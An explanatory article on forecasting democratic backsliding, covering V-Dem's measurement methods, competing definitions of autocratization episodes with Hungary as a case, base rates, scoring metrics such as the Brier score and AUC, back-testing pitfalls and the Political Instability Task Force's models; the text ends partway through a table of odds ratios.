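# Forecasting democratic backsliding, and whether technology variables improve the forecasts

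## What counts as an episode of democratic backsliding?

Democratic backsliding is the weakening of a democracy's institutions by its own rulers. It usually happens in steps, as an elected government takes control of the courts, pressures the press, harasses civil society groups and bends election rules while still holding elections. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo called this pattern "executive aggrandizement" in 2016. Autocratization is a broader term for any substantial decline in democratic qualities, including declines in countries that were already authoritarian and declines caused by military coups.

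Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to forecast, a year or two ahead, which countries will become less democratic. A newer idea is to add data on technology, such as how much a government censors and monitors people online or how much AI capacity a country has. To test whether such data make the forecasts more accurate, researchers need a list of dated episodes that the forecasts either predicted or missed. They have to build this list themselves by scoring every country each year and deciding how large a fall in the score counts as an episode. Their lists disagree, sometimes about very well-known cases.

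### From experts' answers to a score

Most recent forecasting work uses data from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. More than 4,200 scholars and other country experts contribute to the data, according to *Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem Institute's annual survey of the world (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). The data cover over 600 attributes of democracy in 202 countries and territories from 1789 to 2025.

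Some of these attributes are facts that staff can look up, such as the date of an election. Others are contested and need judgment, so V-Dem asks several experts on a country the same question and has them answer on a short scale, usually from 0 to 4. The scale for media censorship, for example, runs from direct and routine censorship at the bottom to almost none at the top.

Experts differ in how strict they are, so one expert's 3 may be another's 2. V-Dem therefore combines their answers with a statistical model rather than a simple average. The model treats each answer as a noisy measurement of an unobserved level, and uses the pattern of answers to estimate how strict and reliable each expert is. It can compare experts because some rate more than one country or the same invented test cases. It produces a best estimate for each country and year, with a range of uncertainty. V-Dem recalculates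 the whole dataset every year as more experts join, so a country's score for 2015 may change from one release to the next. Anyone who tests a forecasting method on today's file is therefore using numbers that no forecaster had at the time.

V-Dem then combines the answers into indices that run from 0 to 1. The Electoral Democracy Index follows the political scientist Robert Dahl's account of what a working electoral democracy needs. It has five components: elected officials (O), suffrage (S), clean elections (C), freedom of association (A) and freedom of expression (X). Half of the index is the product of the five, and half is a weighted average:

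EDI = ½ × (O × S × C × A × X) + ½ × (O/8 + S/8 + C/4 + A/4 + X/4)

A very low score on any one component pulls the product down sharply, and the average moderates that effect. For a country that scores 0.9 on all five components, the product is 0.59, the average is 0.9, and the index is about 0.75. If freedom of expression alone then falls to 0.6, the index drops to about 0.61. A companion measure, the Liberal Democracy Index, adds the rule of law, equal civil liberties, and the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive.

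Researchers often want categories as well as numerical scores, and the Regimes of the World scale sorts countries into four, from least to most democratic. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but they are not free or fair enough to be democratic. An electoral democracy has free and fair multiparty elections and an Electoral Democracy Index above 0.5. A liberal democracy also has civil liberties, equality before the law, and effective judicial and legislative limits on the executive.

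The lines between the steps are a convention. In a commentary in the 2026 report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call them arbitrary and note that countries on either side of a line may be quite similar. Measurement error also makes some countries hard to place. Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies at the end of 2025, but the number could be anywhere from 74 to 95 once they allow for uncertain cases near the line.

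The older Polity scale runs in whole numbers from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). The project's own coders assign the scores from historical and current sources, rating how a country chooses its chief executive, how far other institutions constrain that person, and how open political competition is. They do not score press freedom or civil liberties separately, so a country that keeps its elections and parliament can keep a high score despite considerable erosion elsewhere. The annual worldwide series ends in 2018.

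### Four definitions of the event

The oldest of the four targets comes from the State Failure Task Force, a US-government-funded group of scholars later renamed the Political Instability Task Force. Its data codebook, *PITF* (Marshall, Gurr and Harff 2017), distinguishes four kinds of state failure: revolutionary wars, ethnic wars, genocides and politicides (mass killings of political opponents), and adverse regime changes. It lists 131 adverse regime changes between 1955 and 2016. The working rule for an abrupt turn from elected to authoritarian government is a fall of six or more points on the Polity scale within three years.

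That is a high bar, and the category behind it also includes the collapse of central authority, which may have little to do with democracy. In its statistical models, the task force also merged failures of any kind that overlapped or came within five years of one another, so the event it forecast mixed the loss of democracy with civil war.

The adverse regime transition is much easier to trigger. In V-Dem's *V-Forecast*, a public dashboard of country risks, it means any drop on the Regimes of the World scale from one year to the next. The dashboard gives the probability of at least one such drop within two years. The annual rate of these drops has varied from about 1.4 to 10 percent. The definition is simple and covers autocracies too, since an electoral autocracy that stops holding multiparty elections moves down a step. But the boundaries between categories are arbitrary, so a tiny slip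 across one counts as an event while a large loss within a category doesn't. The two-year window also means that a single drop can count twice. A drop in 2018, for example, is a positive case for both the forecast from 2016 data, which covers 2017 and 2018, and the forecast from 2017 data, which covers 2018 and 2019.

A "closing event" is narrower in scope. V-Dem's Democratic Space Barometer divides democratic governance into six spaces: associational, economic, electoral, governing, individual and informational. V-Dem's *2022-2023 Forecasts* define a closing event as a shift towards more autocratic governance in one of these spaces, and an opening event as the reverse. V-Dem identifies both from year-to-year changes in its indices. This definition can include an attack on the press even if the regime type does not change. But a country may close in one space and open in another during the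 same two years, so a closing event alone does not show that the country as a whole has become less democratic.

The fourth definition treats decline as a process. Researchers had mostly either counted transitions between democracy and autocracy or analysed yearly changes in a score. Maerz, Edgell and colleagues object to both methods in *Episodes of regime transformation*. Counting transitions leaves out countries that declined a long way without becoming autocracies. Analysing yearly changes splits a ten-year decline into ten unconnected events, and it treats a shift of 0.05 as equivalent in Saudi Arabia, which scored 0.02 in 2019, and Denmark, which scored 0.90. Their dataset, Episodes of Regime Transformation, gives each decline a start year, an end year and an outcome. It contains 680 episodes between 1900 and 2019, including movements towards democracy, and only 32 percent of them ended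 in a transition between democracy and autocracy.

The rules use the Electoral Democracy Index. In the codebook by Edgell, Maerz and colleagues (2020), in *Episodes of Regime Transformation Dataset (v2.0) Codebook*, an episode of autocratization works as follows:

- It starts in the first year in which the index falls by at least 0.01.
- It counts only if the total fall over the whole episode reaches at least 0.10.
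- It continues as long as the index keeps falling by at least 0.01 now and then. Five years without such a fall end it.
- A rise of 0.03 or more in a single year also ends it, as does a gradual rise of 0.10 over five years.
- The end date is the last year with a fall of at least 0.01 before one of those stopping conditions.

The five-year limit matches a typical electoral cycle. V-Dem's *get_eps* function, which generates episodes from the raw scores, has the same default values. The 2026 report keeps the 0.01 and 0.10 thresholds, with a few small changes elsewhere in the method. The imagined country that lost a third of its score on freedom of expression, and nothing else, would qualify. The United Kingdom is a similar case, having joined the list in the 2026 report largely because of a fall in freedom of expression and the media.

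Edgell and colleagues use a separate rule to decide whether an episode ends in democratic breakdown. They record a breakdown when the country becomes a closed autocracy, or when it becomes an electoral autocracy and then either holds an election while it is still one or remains one for five years. The waiting period guards against counting a country that falls below the threshold for democracy for a year and then recovers.

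Forecasters benefit from separating the onset of decline from final breakdown because the two seem to have different causes. *How democracies prevail* (2021) reports that strong judicial constraints on the executive are associated with resilience at both stages. Economic development is associated with a lower chance that decline begins, but not with a lower chance of breakdown once it has begun. A model that treats onset and breakdown as one outcome would obscure this difference.

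### Hungary under each definition

Hungary still ranked as a liberal democracy when Viktor Orbán and his party, Fidesz, took office in 2010. According to Nord and colleagues, his government then dismantled checks on the executive, interfered in the running of elections and severely restricted the press, and by 2025 the country's score on the Liberal Democracy Index had fallen by 0.451, the largest fall among the current cases that did not follow a recent democratic opening. One of the four definitions excludes Hungary, even though few specialists would leave it off a list of backsliders.

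| Definition | What triggers it | What Hungary registers |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse regime change | Polity falls six or more points within three years | No event. Polity still gave Hungary its top score, 10, in 2018 |
| Adverse regime transition | Any yearly step down on Regimes of the World | Two events: loss of liberal-democracy status between 2010 and 2017, then electoral autocracy in 2018 |
| Closing event | A yearly shift towards autocracy in one of six spaces | No single year. Each space has its own dates, and the electoral, governing and informational spaces are the obvious candidates |
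| Episode of autocratization | A fall of 0.01 in a year, adding up to at least 0.10 | One event, beginning in 2010 and still running in 2025 |

A forecaster who gave Hungary a low risk in 2009 was right by the first definition and badly wrong by the last. The 2018 transition was much easier to forecast than the 2010 turn, because by then the decline was eight years old. A model's warning in 2016 or 2017 would still have had some value, but an accuracy figure that pools the two kinds of case will overstate how well the model predicts the start of a decline.

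The four definitions agree more closely when a democracy ends suddenly. Mali had held elections for two decades, and many observers considered it a model democracy, before soldiers overthrew the government in March 2012. A coup like this should count as backsliding in the same year under all four definitions. They differ more on slow erosion, which has been more common in recent years.

### The count at the end of 2025

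Using the episode method, Nord and colleagues count 44 countries that were autocratizing in 2025, up from 12 in 2005 but down from a peak of 50 in 2021. These 44 make up nearly a quarter of the world's countries and have 41 percent of its people. Only 18 countries were democratizing.

The narrower term, backsliding, covers only the 28 of the 44 countries that were democracies when their decline began. The other 16 were autocracies growing harsher. By 2025, 15 of the 28 had ceased to be democracies. Ten countries joined the list in the 2026 report and eleven left it, but Nord and colleagues regard only four of the departures, those of Gabon, Lebanon, Mauritius and South Korea, as good news. A country can leave the list without recovering, as earlier episodes in Russia and Türkiye ended because a stable autocracy was already in place.

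The main problem with training a model on this count is that V-Dem identifies episodes retrospectively. An episode enters the count only when the losses add up to 0.10, and V-Dem then dates it back to its beginning. Croatia first appears in the 2026 report, with a decline that goes back to 2012. Cambodia's goes back to 2015. The figure for 2021 has also risen since V-Dem first published it. Eight more countries, including Portugal, Bulgaria and Namibia, had lost at least 0.075 by the end of 2025 and need only a small further drop to qualify. Some recent years that the data now show as free of backsliding will later be counted as part of an episode, and a model trained on the current data will learn to treat the warning signs in those years as false alarms.

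Yearly changes look less alarming. The four principal investigators note that the world average on the Electoral Democracy Index fell only from 0.485 to 0.483 between 2024 and 2025, and that 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change on the Liberal Democracy Index. The United States was the main exception. Its Electoral Democracy Index fell from 0.84 to 0.74, enough in a single year to reach the threshold for an episode, even though V-Dem reassesses most of its election indicators only in election years and so left them unchanged. The investigators stand by the data, but they find some of the report's conclusions "overstated and lacking in nuance" and call the start and end points of episodes arbitrary in many respects.

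### Do expert scores exaggerate the decline?

A more basic problem is that the experts' ratings may be biased. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2023 that talk of democratic decline has become pervasive, and that experts influenced by it may give countries lower scores. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, by Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, adds a milder version of this argument. Experts may have become more demanding, so that the same conduct earned a higher score in 2000 than in 2020. To test for bias, Little and Meng built an index using only observable features of democracy, which depend little on a rater's mood. The index showed little change over the past few decades.

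Carl Henrik Knutsen, one of V-Dem's principal investigators, and his co-authors replied in 2024 that Little and Meng's index has faults in its concept of democracy, choice of indicators, method of combining them and coverage of countries. Little and Meng do not offer it as an adequate yearly measure. Most recent backsliders have not abolished elections, outlawed all opposition or dissolved the legislature, as Weitzel and colleagues observe. They have gained an unfair advantage in subtler ways. An index of hard facts may stay flat while this happens, so a flat index is weak evidence against backsliding.

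Weitzel and colleagues wanted the objectivity of observable facts without the faults of a home-made index. They collected 26 such facts, including the vote and seat shares of the largest parties, changes of government and the share of people with the right to vote. They trained a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, to reproduce existing democracy scores from these indicators alone, using only data from before 2000, when backsliding was not yet a fashionable idea. They then used the model to score 167 countries from 2000 to 2022 and compared the results with the experts' scores. If the decline in the experts' scores came only from the experts' pessimism, the model's scores should show no decline.

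The model's scores also show a decline, but it is later and smaller than the one in V-Dem's ratings. V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, averaged over the 167 countries, fell from a peak of 0.531 in 2012 to 0.494 in 2022. The model's version fell from a peak of 0.553 in 2017 to 0.542 in 2022, a drop within the model's margin of error. For Polity, the model's scores almost match the published ones. The ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries every year, fall from 2006, while the model's version keeps rising until 2017. Freedom House reworded some of its questions and guidelines for the 2006 edition and greatly enlarged its staff of analysts, which may explain much of the gap. Moving the training cut-off to 2005 or 2010 hardly changed the results.

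V-Dem's experts rate Hungary as less democratic than the observable facts suggest, as they do India, Turkey, Thailand and several other countries. The experts may be too pessimistic, or they may know about things those facts don't capture, and Weitzel and colleagues leave both possibilities open. In Hungary's case the second seems more likely, because pressure on the media and the capture of oversight bodies do not appear in vote shares. A model trained on twentieth-century regimes might also underrate a method of decline that leaves elections standing. Gerring and Knutsen are both principal investigators of V-Dem, so the main replies to Little and Meng come partly from inside the project being criticized.

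A constant bias would matter little, since all four definitions depend on change and a constant error mostly cancels out. A growing bias, however, can create false episodes. If Little and Meng are right, part of the recent rise in episodes reflects a change in the raters, and a model trained on V-Dem scores partly learns to predict how pessimistic experts will be next year. The model could still look very accurate, because many of its predictors come from the same experts as the outcome. (Whether experts are also too pessimistic in their own forecasts is a separate issue.) The remedy would be to check each model against outcomes that require less judgment, such as whether a losing incumbent gave up office.

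If Knutsen and his co-authors are right, a target based on observable indicators would record no backsliding in Hungary's first years under Orbán, and would penalise a model that correctly predicted it.

The mapping study suggests something in between. By 2022 the average gap between the experts' scores and the model's was 0.048, almost half the 0.10 threshold for an episode. The gap varies by country, and clear cases such as Hungary would still count as episodes after a correction of that size, but cases that only just reach 0.10 might not. A careful test would keep the episode as its target and repeat the analysis with a higher threshold and with scores rebuilt from observable facts. Results that hold in all three versions would be the most reliable.

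## How rare are these episodes, and what must a forecast beat?

A base rate is how often an event happens in a given group of countries over a given period. A forecaster who knows nothing else about a country can look fairly accurate by quoting the base rate, so a useful model has to beat it. The rate depends on the definition of decline and how far ahead the forecast reaches.

V-Dem's forecasters put the base rate of adverse regime transitions at about 4 percent. According to *Varieties of Forecasts*, the working paper that introduced the project, this is a country's chance of at least one such transition over two years. It is an average over data that begin in 1970, and the rate in recent years seems to be higher. Daniel Treisman's *Is democracy in danger?* (2021) lists 11 democracies that moved down a category on V-Dem's scale in 2019 and 2020. Those 11 are 6.5 percent of the 169 countries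 in the forecasts, not counting electoral autocracies that became closed ones.

Net totals understate how often democracies decline, because new democracies offset lost ones. Kaufman (2025) notes that V-Dem's count of democracies fell only from 96 to 90 between 2016 and 2022, and the number of countries that Freedom House rates "free" fell from 90 to 84 between 2013 and 2023. Treisman counts 40 breakdowns of democracy between 2000 and 2018 in V-Dem's data and 22 in Freedom House's.

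The table lists these counts alongside others from Nord and colleagues. The yearly rates for episodes and breakdowns are rough because the number of countries at risk changes over time.

| Event | Count | Approximate base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse regime transition | Average since 1970 | 4 percent of countries per two years |
| Start of an autocratization episode | 105 in 25 years | 2.3 percent of countries a year |
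| Being in an episode | 44 countries in 2025 | 25 percent of countries |
| Breakdown of democracy (V-Dem) | 40 in 2000–2018 | 2.3 percent of democracies a year |
| Loss of "free" status (Freedom House) | 22 in 2000–2018 | 1.3 percent of free countries a year |
| One-year fall on the Liberal Democracy Index larger than that of the United States in 2025 | 35 since 1789 | 0.14 percent of country-years |

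### Income and the age of a democracy

Some democracies run a much higher risk than others. Treisman estimated the differences with survival models, which give the hazard, meaning the chance that a democracy ends in a particular year if it has lasted until then. His data go back to the early 1800s, and the predictors include income, economic growth, years of democracy, earlier breakdowns and how democratic the neighbouring countries are.

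Richer, older and faster-growing democracies broke down less often. In the version that uses Polity scores, a country with 2.7 times the income of another had a hazard of breakdown about 46 percent lower, other things being equal, and each extra percentage point of growth cut the hazard by about 8 percent. Almost three-quarters of the Polity breakdowns happened in countries that had been democratic for less than 20 years and had incomes below $10,000 per person. Excluding foreign occupations, no democracy had failed at an income above about $26,000 or after more than 52 years of democracy. *Why Democracies Survive*, an essay on breakdowns between 1920 and 2019, also finds that affluent democracies are very likely to last, with a few exceptions such as Turkey.

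For the United States, the yearly hazard of democratic breakdown in the latest available data was 1 in 2,500 using Polity's definition, 1 in 1,400 using V-Dem's and about 1 in 170 using Freedom House's. It was 1 in 5 million using the Lexical Index, a dataset that records whether countries meet specific electoral standards. Treisman advises against taking the exact figures too seriously, and the wide spread between them supports that advice. All four imply that breakdown was very unlikely.

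The estimates are also surprisingly low for countries where democracy did collapse. The estimated hazard was 11 percent for Chile in 1972, the year before its military coup, and about 5 percent for Germany in 1932. A good forecaster using these predictors would have said that democracy would probably survive the year in both countries.

The income ceiling only summarizes past cases, so one new case can raise it. In a 2018 article for Good Authority, a political science website, Treisman put it at $22,000. Three years later it was $26,000, the income of Hungary when it ceased to be a democracy in 2018. The richest country to lose its status as a liberal democracy in Treisman's data was Poland, at $25,000 in 2016. The United States lost that status in 2025, and its income was already $55,000 in 2018. It is still an electoral democracy on V-Dem's scale, so its decline does not refute his estimate,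 and Stanford's Europe Center, in *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, reports that he considered an erosion in quality "quite plausible" there. But the American case does mean that a low hazard of breakdown is a poor guide to the risk of backsliding.

Researchers also disagree about which predictors matter. *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy*, an American Federation of Teachers article about the research in Rau and Stokes's *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (2024), reports that inequality now predicts erosion, while wealth, growth and the age of a democracy are not the key factors. Treisman found no sign that inequality raises the risk of breakdown. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Treisman studied complete breakdowns, many of them coups, over a long period, whereas Rau and Stokes studied gradual erosion in this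 century and accept that the evidence from the age of coups was mixed. Both inequality and income therefore belong among the standard covariates for forecasting backsliding.

### Starting to decline and continuing to decline

About four countries enter an episode of autocratization in an average year, but 44 countries were in an episode in 2025. Forecasting which countries will continue to decline is much easier than forecasting which will start to.

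Nord and colleagues' 2026 list of autocratizing countries includes 34 of the 45 countries on the previous year's list. A forecaster who copied the old list would have been right about 76 percent of the countries on it and would have found 77 percent of the countries on the new list. Any model that forecasts which countries will be autocratizing next year has to beat these figures.

Part of the persistence comes from the five-year rule for ending an episode, which can keep a stalled decline on the list. Comoros was on the list published in 2025, although V-Dem now dates the end of its decline to 2020.

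The start of a decline is hard to forecast because the country's score has not yet begun to fall. Forecasters have to rely on conditions such as income and past instability, which may stay the same for decades. These conditions help identify vulnerable countries, but not the year in which a leader will act.

Forecasts of yearly scores must beat a similar baseline, which predicts no change. Large sudden falls are very rare. Since 2000, only six one-year falls on the Liberal Democracy Index have been larger than the American one in 2025. Five came with military coups, and the sixth with a self-coup in Tunisia, where the sitting president seized extra powers. V-Dem's Democratic Space Barometer forecasts stability as a separate outcome, giving the probability that each democratic space in a country will neither open nor close over the next two years.

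"No change" is also the harder baseline to beat for adverse regime transitions, because a transition is a single step down and a country that took one last year won't necessarily take another.

### Scoring 169 forecasts

Suppose a model forecasts adverse regime transitions for 169 countries. At a base rate of 4 percent, about seven of them will have one. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of yes-or-no answers that are correct. A forecaster who always answers "no" gets 162 countries right, or 96 percent, but identifies no country at risk.

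Now suppose the model flags 20 countries, and five of them are among the seven. It is right about 152 countries, so its accuracy is only 90 percent, lower than that of the forecaster who always answers "no". Precision and recall give a fairer picture:

Precision = events caught ÷ countries flagged = 5 ÷ 20 = 25 percent

Recall = events caught ÷ all events = 5 ÷ 7 = 71 percent

Picking 20 countries at random would catch fewer than one event on average, a precision of 4 percent. The model's precision is six times as high, but three out of four of its alarms are still false. That may be accurate enough for an aid agency deciding which countries to watch more closely, but it is not accurate enough for a government deciding whether to cut off aid.

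Most models give probabilities, and the Brier score measures how close these come to what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability for country i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0. If a forecaster gives every country the base rate b, and the event happens at exactly that rate, the score is b × (1 − b). At 4 percent that is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384. With seven events among 169 countries, the actual rate is 4.1 percent, so a constant 4 percent forecast scores 0.0397 and a constant forecast of zero scores 0.0414.

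These numbers are hard to interpret on their own, so forecasters often report the improvement over a baseline:

Brier skill = 1 − (model's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

If the model assigns a 25 percent probability to each of its 20 flagged countries and 1.3 percent to each of the rest, it scores 0.0339, which is 15 percent better than the constant forecast. If it assigns 100 percent to the same 20 countries and zero to the rest, it scores 0.1006, more than twice as bad as the constant forecast.

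Two other measures look only at how the model ranks countries. AUC-ROC compares every country that had an event with every country that did not, and measures how often the model gave the first a higher risk:

AUC-ROC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (events × non-events)

The example has 7 × 162 = 1,134 pairs. The model ranks 735 correctly, ties on 369 and gets 30 wrong, so its AUC-ROC is 0.81. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

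AUC-PR summarises precision and recall as the forecaster moves down the ranked list and flags more and more countries. A common way to calculate it is:

AUC-PR = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ

Rₖ and Pₖ are recall and precision at step k. The example has two steps, one for the 20 flagged countries and one for the rest, and gives an AUC-PR of 0.19. Random guessing would score about 0.04, the base rate.

AUC-PR is the more demanding measure for rare events. If the model flagged 35 countries and still caught only five events, its precision would fall from 25 to 14 percent and its AUC-PR from 0.19 to 0.11. Its AUC-ROC would fall only from 0.81 to 0.76, because 15 extra false alarms are few compared with 162 non-events. However, AUC-PR scores are not comparable between events with different base rates, because guessing scores 0.04 for adverse regime transitions but 0.25 for being in an episode in 2025.

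| Forecast for 169 countries, 7 events | Accuracy | Brier score | AUC-ROC | AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 percent | 96 percent | 0.0414 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Always 4 percent | 96 percent | 0.0397 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 20 countries at 25 percent, the rest at 1.3 percent | 90 percent | 0.0339 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| The same 20 at 100 percent, the rest at 0 | 90 percent | 0.1006 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

Accuracy for the probability forecasts in the table counts the 20 flagged countries as "yes" answers. The two versions of the model have the same AUC scores because they rank the countries in the same order, but only one of them has sensible probabilities. Calibration is the name for this quality. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about 10 percent of the time when the forecast is 10 percent, and so on for other values. To check it, a researcher sorts the forecasts into groups with similar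 probabilities and splits the Brier score into parts:

Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − b)² + b(1 − b)

For each group k, nₖ is the number of forecasts, pₖ the average probability and oₖ the share of countries that had the event. The first term is the calibration error. The second rewards the forecaster for separating high-risk countries from low-risk ones. The third depends only on how common the event is. The formula is exact if all the forecasts within each group are the same.

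Forecasting the base rate for every country gives no calibration error, but it doesn't distinguish high-risk countries from low-risk ones. V-Dem's model of adverse regime transitions keeps most of its forecasts fairly close to the base rate. V-Dem's *The Predicting Adverse Regime Transitions (PART)* reports that 75 percent of the model's risk scores lie between 3.8 and 5.6 percent, so a forecast of 10 percent is a strong warning. Bright Line Watch's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* found that human experts, by contrast, gave bad events higher probabilities than the rate at which those events occurred.

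One round of forecasts is weak evidence of how good a model is. If the model in the example had caught four events instead of five, its recall would have dropped from 71 to 57 percent. Calibration is even harder to check. If 20 countries each have an independent 10 percent risk, there is a 12 percent chance that none will have an event. Researchers therefore pool forecasts for many years, which requires making forecasts for past years whose outcomes they already know.

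### Fitting the past, back-testing and forecasting live

In-sample fit, which measures how well a model reproduces the data it was trained on, is the weakest kind of evidence because a flexible model with hundreds of variables can match past events that it could never have predicted. Historical explanations have a similar problem. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) argues that democracy's current difficulties, including those of the United States, were "predictable, if not widely predicted". That may be true, but the right warning signs are easier to pick out once the outcome is known.

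A back-test withholds some past data from training and uses it to test the model's forecasts. V-Dem's forecasters first train on data from 1970 to 2009, then use 2010 data to forecast 2011 and 2012. Then they add another year to the training data and repeat. Because each forecast covers two years, the outcome for a forecast from 2009 data includes 2011 and would not have been fully known at the end of 2010. A strict back-test leaves such cases out of the training data.

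Treisman ran a much simpler back-test. He gave his model only two predictors, a country's income in the previous year and a measure of state capacity, and trained it on data up to 1999. For 2000 to 2018, it predicted 22 breakdowns on Polity's definition, and 22 happened. It predicted 24 for Freedom House, against an actual 22, and 30 for the Lexical Index, against 31. It did badly on V-Dem's definition, predicting 19 breakdowns when there were 40. Its AUC-ROC was between 0.76 and 0.82 on the four measures, about the same as the model in the example. An elaborate model should be able to beat that.

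Live forecasts, which are published before the outcome is known, are the best test because hindsight cannot influence them, but they are few and expensive to maintain. V-Dem's forecasts of adverse regime transitions end with 2022 and 2023. The *Forecasts* page of DevLab, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, lists November 2024 as the date of its last forecast of civic space (citizens' freedom to organise and speak). The group lost its forecasting funds three months later, when the Trump administration cancelled the programme that supported it.

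Most of the evidence therefore comes from back-tests, which usually use the latest version of the data and so make models look more accurate than they would have been at the time. V-Dem's yearly revisions can include scores from experts who already know how events turned out. Treisman considered using V-Dem's measure of political polarization as a predictor, but rejected it partly for this reason. An expert who knows that a democracy collapsed in a given year is likely to assume it was polarized the year before. A model that uses this score can then appear to predict the collapse, even though knowledge of the collapse influenced the score. The same problem can affect any predictor that depends on expert judgment, but it is much smaller for figures that nobody revises after a coup.

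Revisions also change the outcomes researchers use to check forecasts. Using the lists V-Dem published at the time, copying the previous year's autocratizers would have found 77 percent of those in 2025. Using the newest data, it would have found all 44, because V-Dem now dates the start of all these declines to 2024 or earlier. Even the American episode formally begins with a fall in 2024, the year before Donald Trump's second term. Back-testing on the newest data therefore makes this simple baseline look better too, and a model that only matches it may seem impressive if researchers leave the baseline out.

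The best remedy is to train and test each model on the release that was available at the time. This is possible in principle because V-Dem numbers its releases. Its forecasts for 2022 and 2023 used version 12, and the 2026 report uses version 16. Forecasters also need to decide in advance which release they will use to judge the outcome, because a late addition such as Croatia can turn a correct "no" into a miss.

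## How did the Political Instability Task Force predict regime collapse, and did its model last?

In 1994 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) set up the State Failure Task Force at the request of Vice President Al Gore. Its members were mostly academics consulting for the agency. They searched unclassified data going back to 1955 for conditions that tend to come before civil war, mass killing or the sudden collapse of a government. Their main data set eventually held 1,231 variables, many of them versions of the same measure.

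The group later became the Political Instability Task Force, still managed by the CIA. In *Fragility, Instability, and the Failure of States*, Marshall (2008), a member since 1998, attributes its low public profile largely to those intelligence connections. The political forecasting consultancy Parus Analytics dates the active use of the task force's forecasting models to about 2005. The US government required the task force to exclude the United States from its analyses, and the task force itself excluded countries with fewer than half a million people.

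### The error in the early forecasts

State failures are rare, and collecting data on every country in every year was expensive. The task force therefore borrowed the case-control method from medicine, in which researchers studying a rare cancer compare all the patients they can find with a sample of healthy people. The task force kept every failure and drew a random sample of the country-years without one.

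This sampling method saves a lot of work, but it makes failure look far more common than it is, and a model trained on such a sample will overestimate the risk everywhere unless the researcher corrects for it. *Improving Forecasts of State Failure* (King and Zeng 2001), the first independent scholarly evaluation of the project, found that the task force had not made this correction. The task force's forecast probabilities were too large, its causal conclusions were biased in unpredictable directions, and it exaggerated its accuracy.

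The correction works on odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen:

Corrected odds = model's odds × [τ ÷ (1 − τ)] ÷ [s ÷ (1 − s)]

Here s is the share of failures in the sample and τ is their share among all country-years. If a quarter of the sample are failures, but only about 1.6 percent of all country-years are, the model's odds are about 20 times too high. King (2005) gives two examples in *State Failure*. The task force put Brazil's probability of failure at 0.72, but the same model, correctly interpreted, put it at 0.11. Somalia's fell from 0.45 to 0.04.

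The correction divides every country's odds by the same number, so the model's ranking stays the same, with Brazil still above Somalia, and the mistake does not affect its AUC-ROC. The mistake does matter to an official who reads 0.72 as a near-certain crisis, and to a forecaster choosing the level at which to raise an alarm.

The task force flagged any country above 0.26, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.016 after correction. Flagging a country at probability p makes sense if missing a failure is (1 ÷ p) − 1 times as bad as a false alarm. A cut-off of 0.25 treats a missed failure as three times as bad, which may be what the task force intended, but the corrected figure treats it as about 60 times as bad. King and Zeng note that people living in the countries at risk might think even 60 too low, and they suggest asking policymakers what value they would choose.

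They also built a better model from the same data. It kept the task force's three predictors (democracy, openness to trade and infant mortality) and added military size, population density and legislative effectiveness. Instead of a single logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, they averaged 13 small neural networks, which can pick up combinations of conditions that a regression misses. They filled gaps in the data with a method that accounts for the uncertainty in the missing values.

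The new model beat the corrected version of the old one whatever the relative weight given to misses and false alarms. But it needed all of these changes to do so, which suggests that its lead was narrow at some weightings. The sampling correction made the largest difference, followed by the neural networks, the averaging, and the extra predictors. Despite their criticism, King and Zeng considered the task force's data the best and most carefully collected on the subject.

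### Building the 2010 model

*A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) presented the task force's best-known model, which was designed to forecast the start of instability two years ahead.

The Political Instability Task Force first pooled its four kinds of failure, from civil war to adverse regime change, into a single outcome called instability. This gave 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003, of which 71 combined several kinds of event and 44 were adverse regime changes alone. Onsets took place in 1.9 percent of country-years. The team could use only 117 of the onsets, because it had no reliable data from two years beforehand for newly independent countries and a few early cases.

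Next, they matched each onset with three controls, chosen at random from countries in the same region that were stable at the time. For an African country where instability began in 1969, the controls were three African countries without instability from at least 1965 to 1971, and the data for all four came from 1967. Without matching, the model would mostly have reflected the fact that Africa was less stable than western Europe. The team drew three sets of 351 controls and tested every candidate model on each set.

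They then used a form of logistic regression that compares each onset only with its own controls. They kept a predictor if it made the model better at telling onsets from controls. Statistical significance alone was not enough. Four predictors survived:

- Regime type, in five categories that the team built from two of the ratings behind the Polity scale, one for how openly a country chooses its chief executive and one for how competitive political participation is.
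- Infant mortality, relative to the world average in that year.
- Conflict in the neighbourhood, meaning major armed conflict in four or more bordering states.
- State-led discrimination, meaning severe political or economic discrimination against at least one minority.

The regime categories gave the model most of its predictive power. Full autocracies, such as North Korea, have neither real competition for the top office nor free participation. Partial autocracies, such as Singapore or Jordan, have some of one or the other. Full democracies combine free and fair elections with open, settled political participation. Partial democracies fall short on one of these counts, and the team split them according to whether their politics was factional, meaning polarized, winner-take-all competition between blocs pursuing their own group's interests, as in Venezuela in the early 2000s or Thailand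 before its 2006 coup.

The results are odds ratios. An odds ratio of 6 means that the odds of instability are six times those of the comparison group, other things being equal. For regime type, the comparison group is full autocracies. For infant mortality, the ratio compares a country at the 75th percentile with one at the 25th. An asterisk marks a result that could easily be due to chance.

| Predictor | All instability | Civil war | Adverse regime change |
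|---|---|---|---|
| Partial autocracy | 6.4 | 7.0 | 17 |
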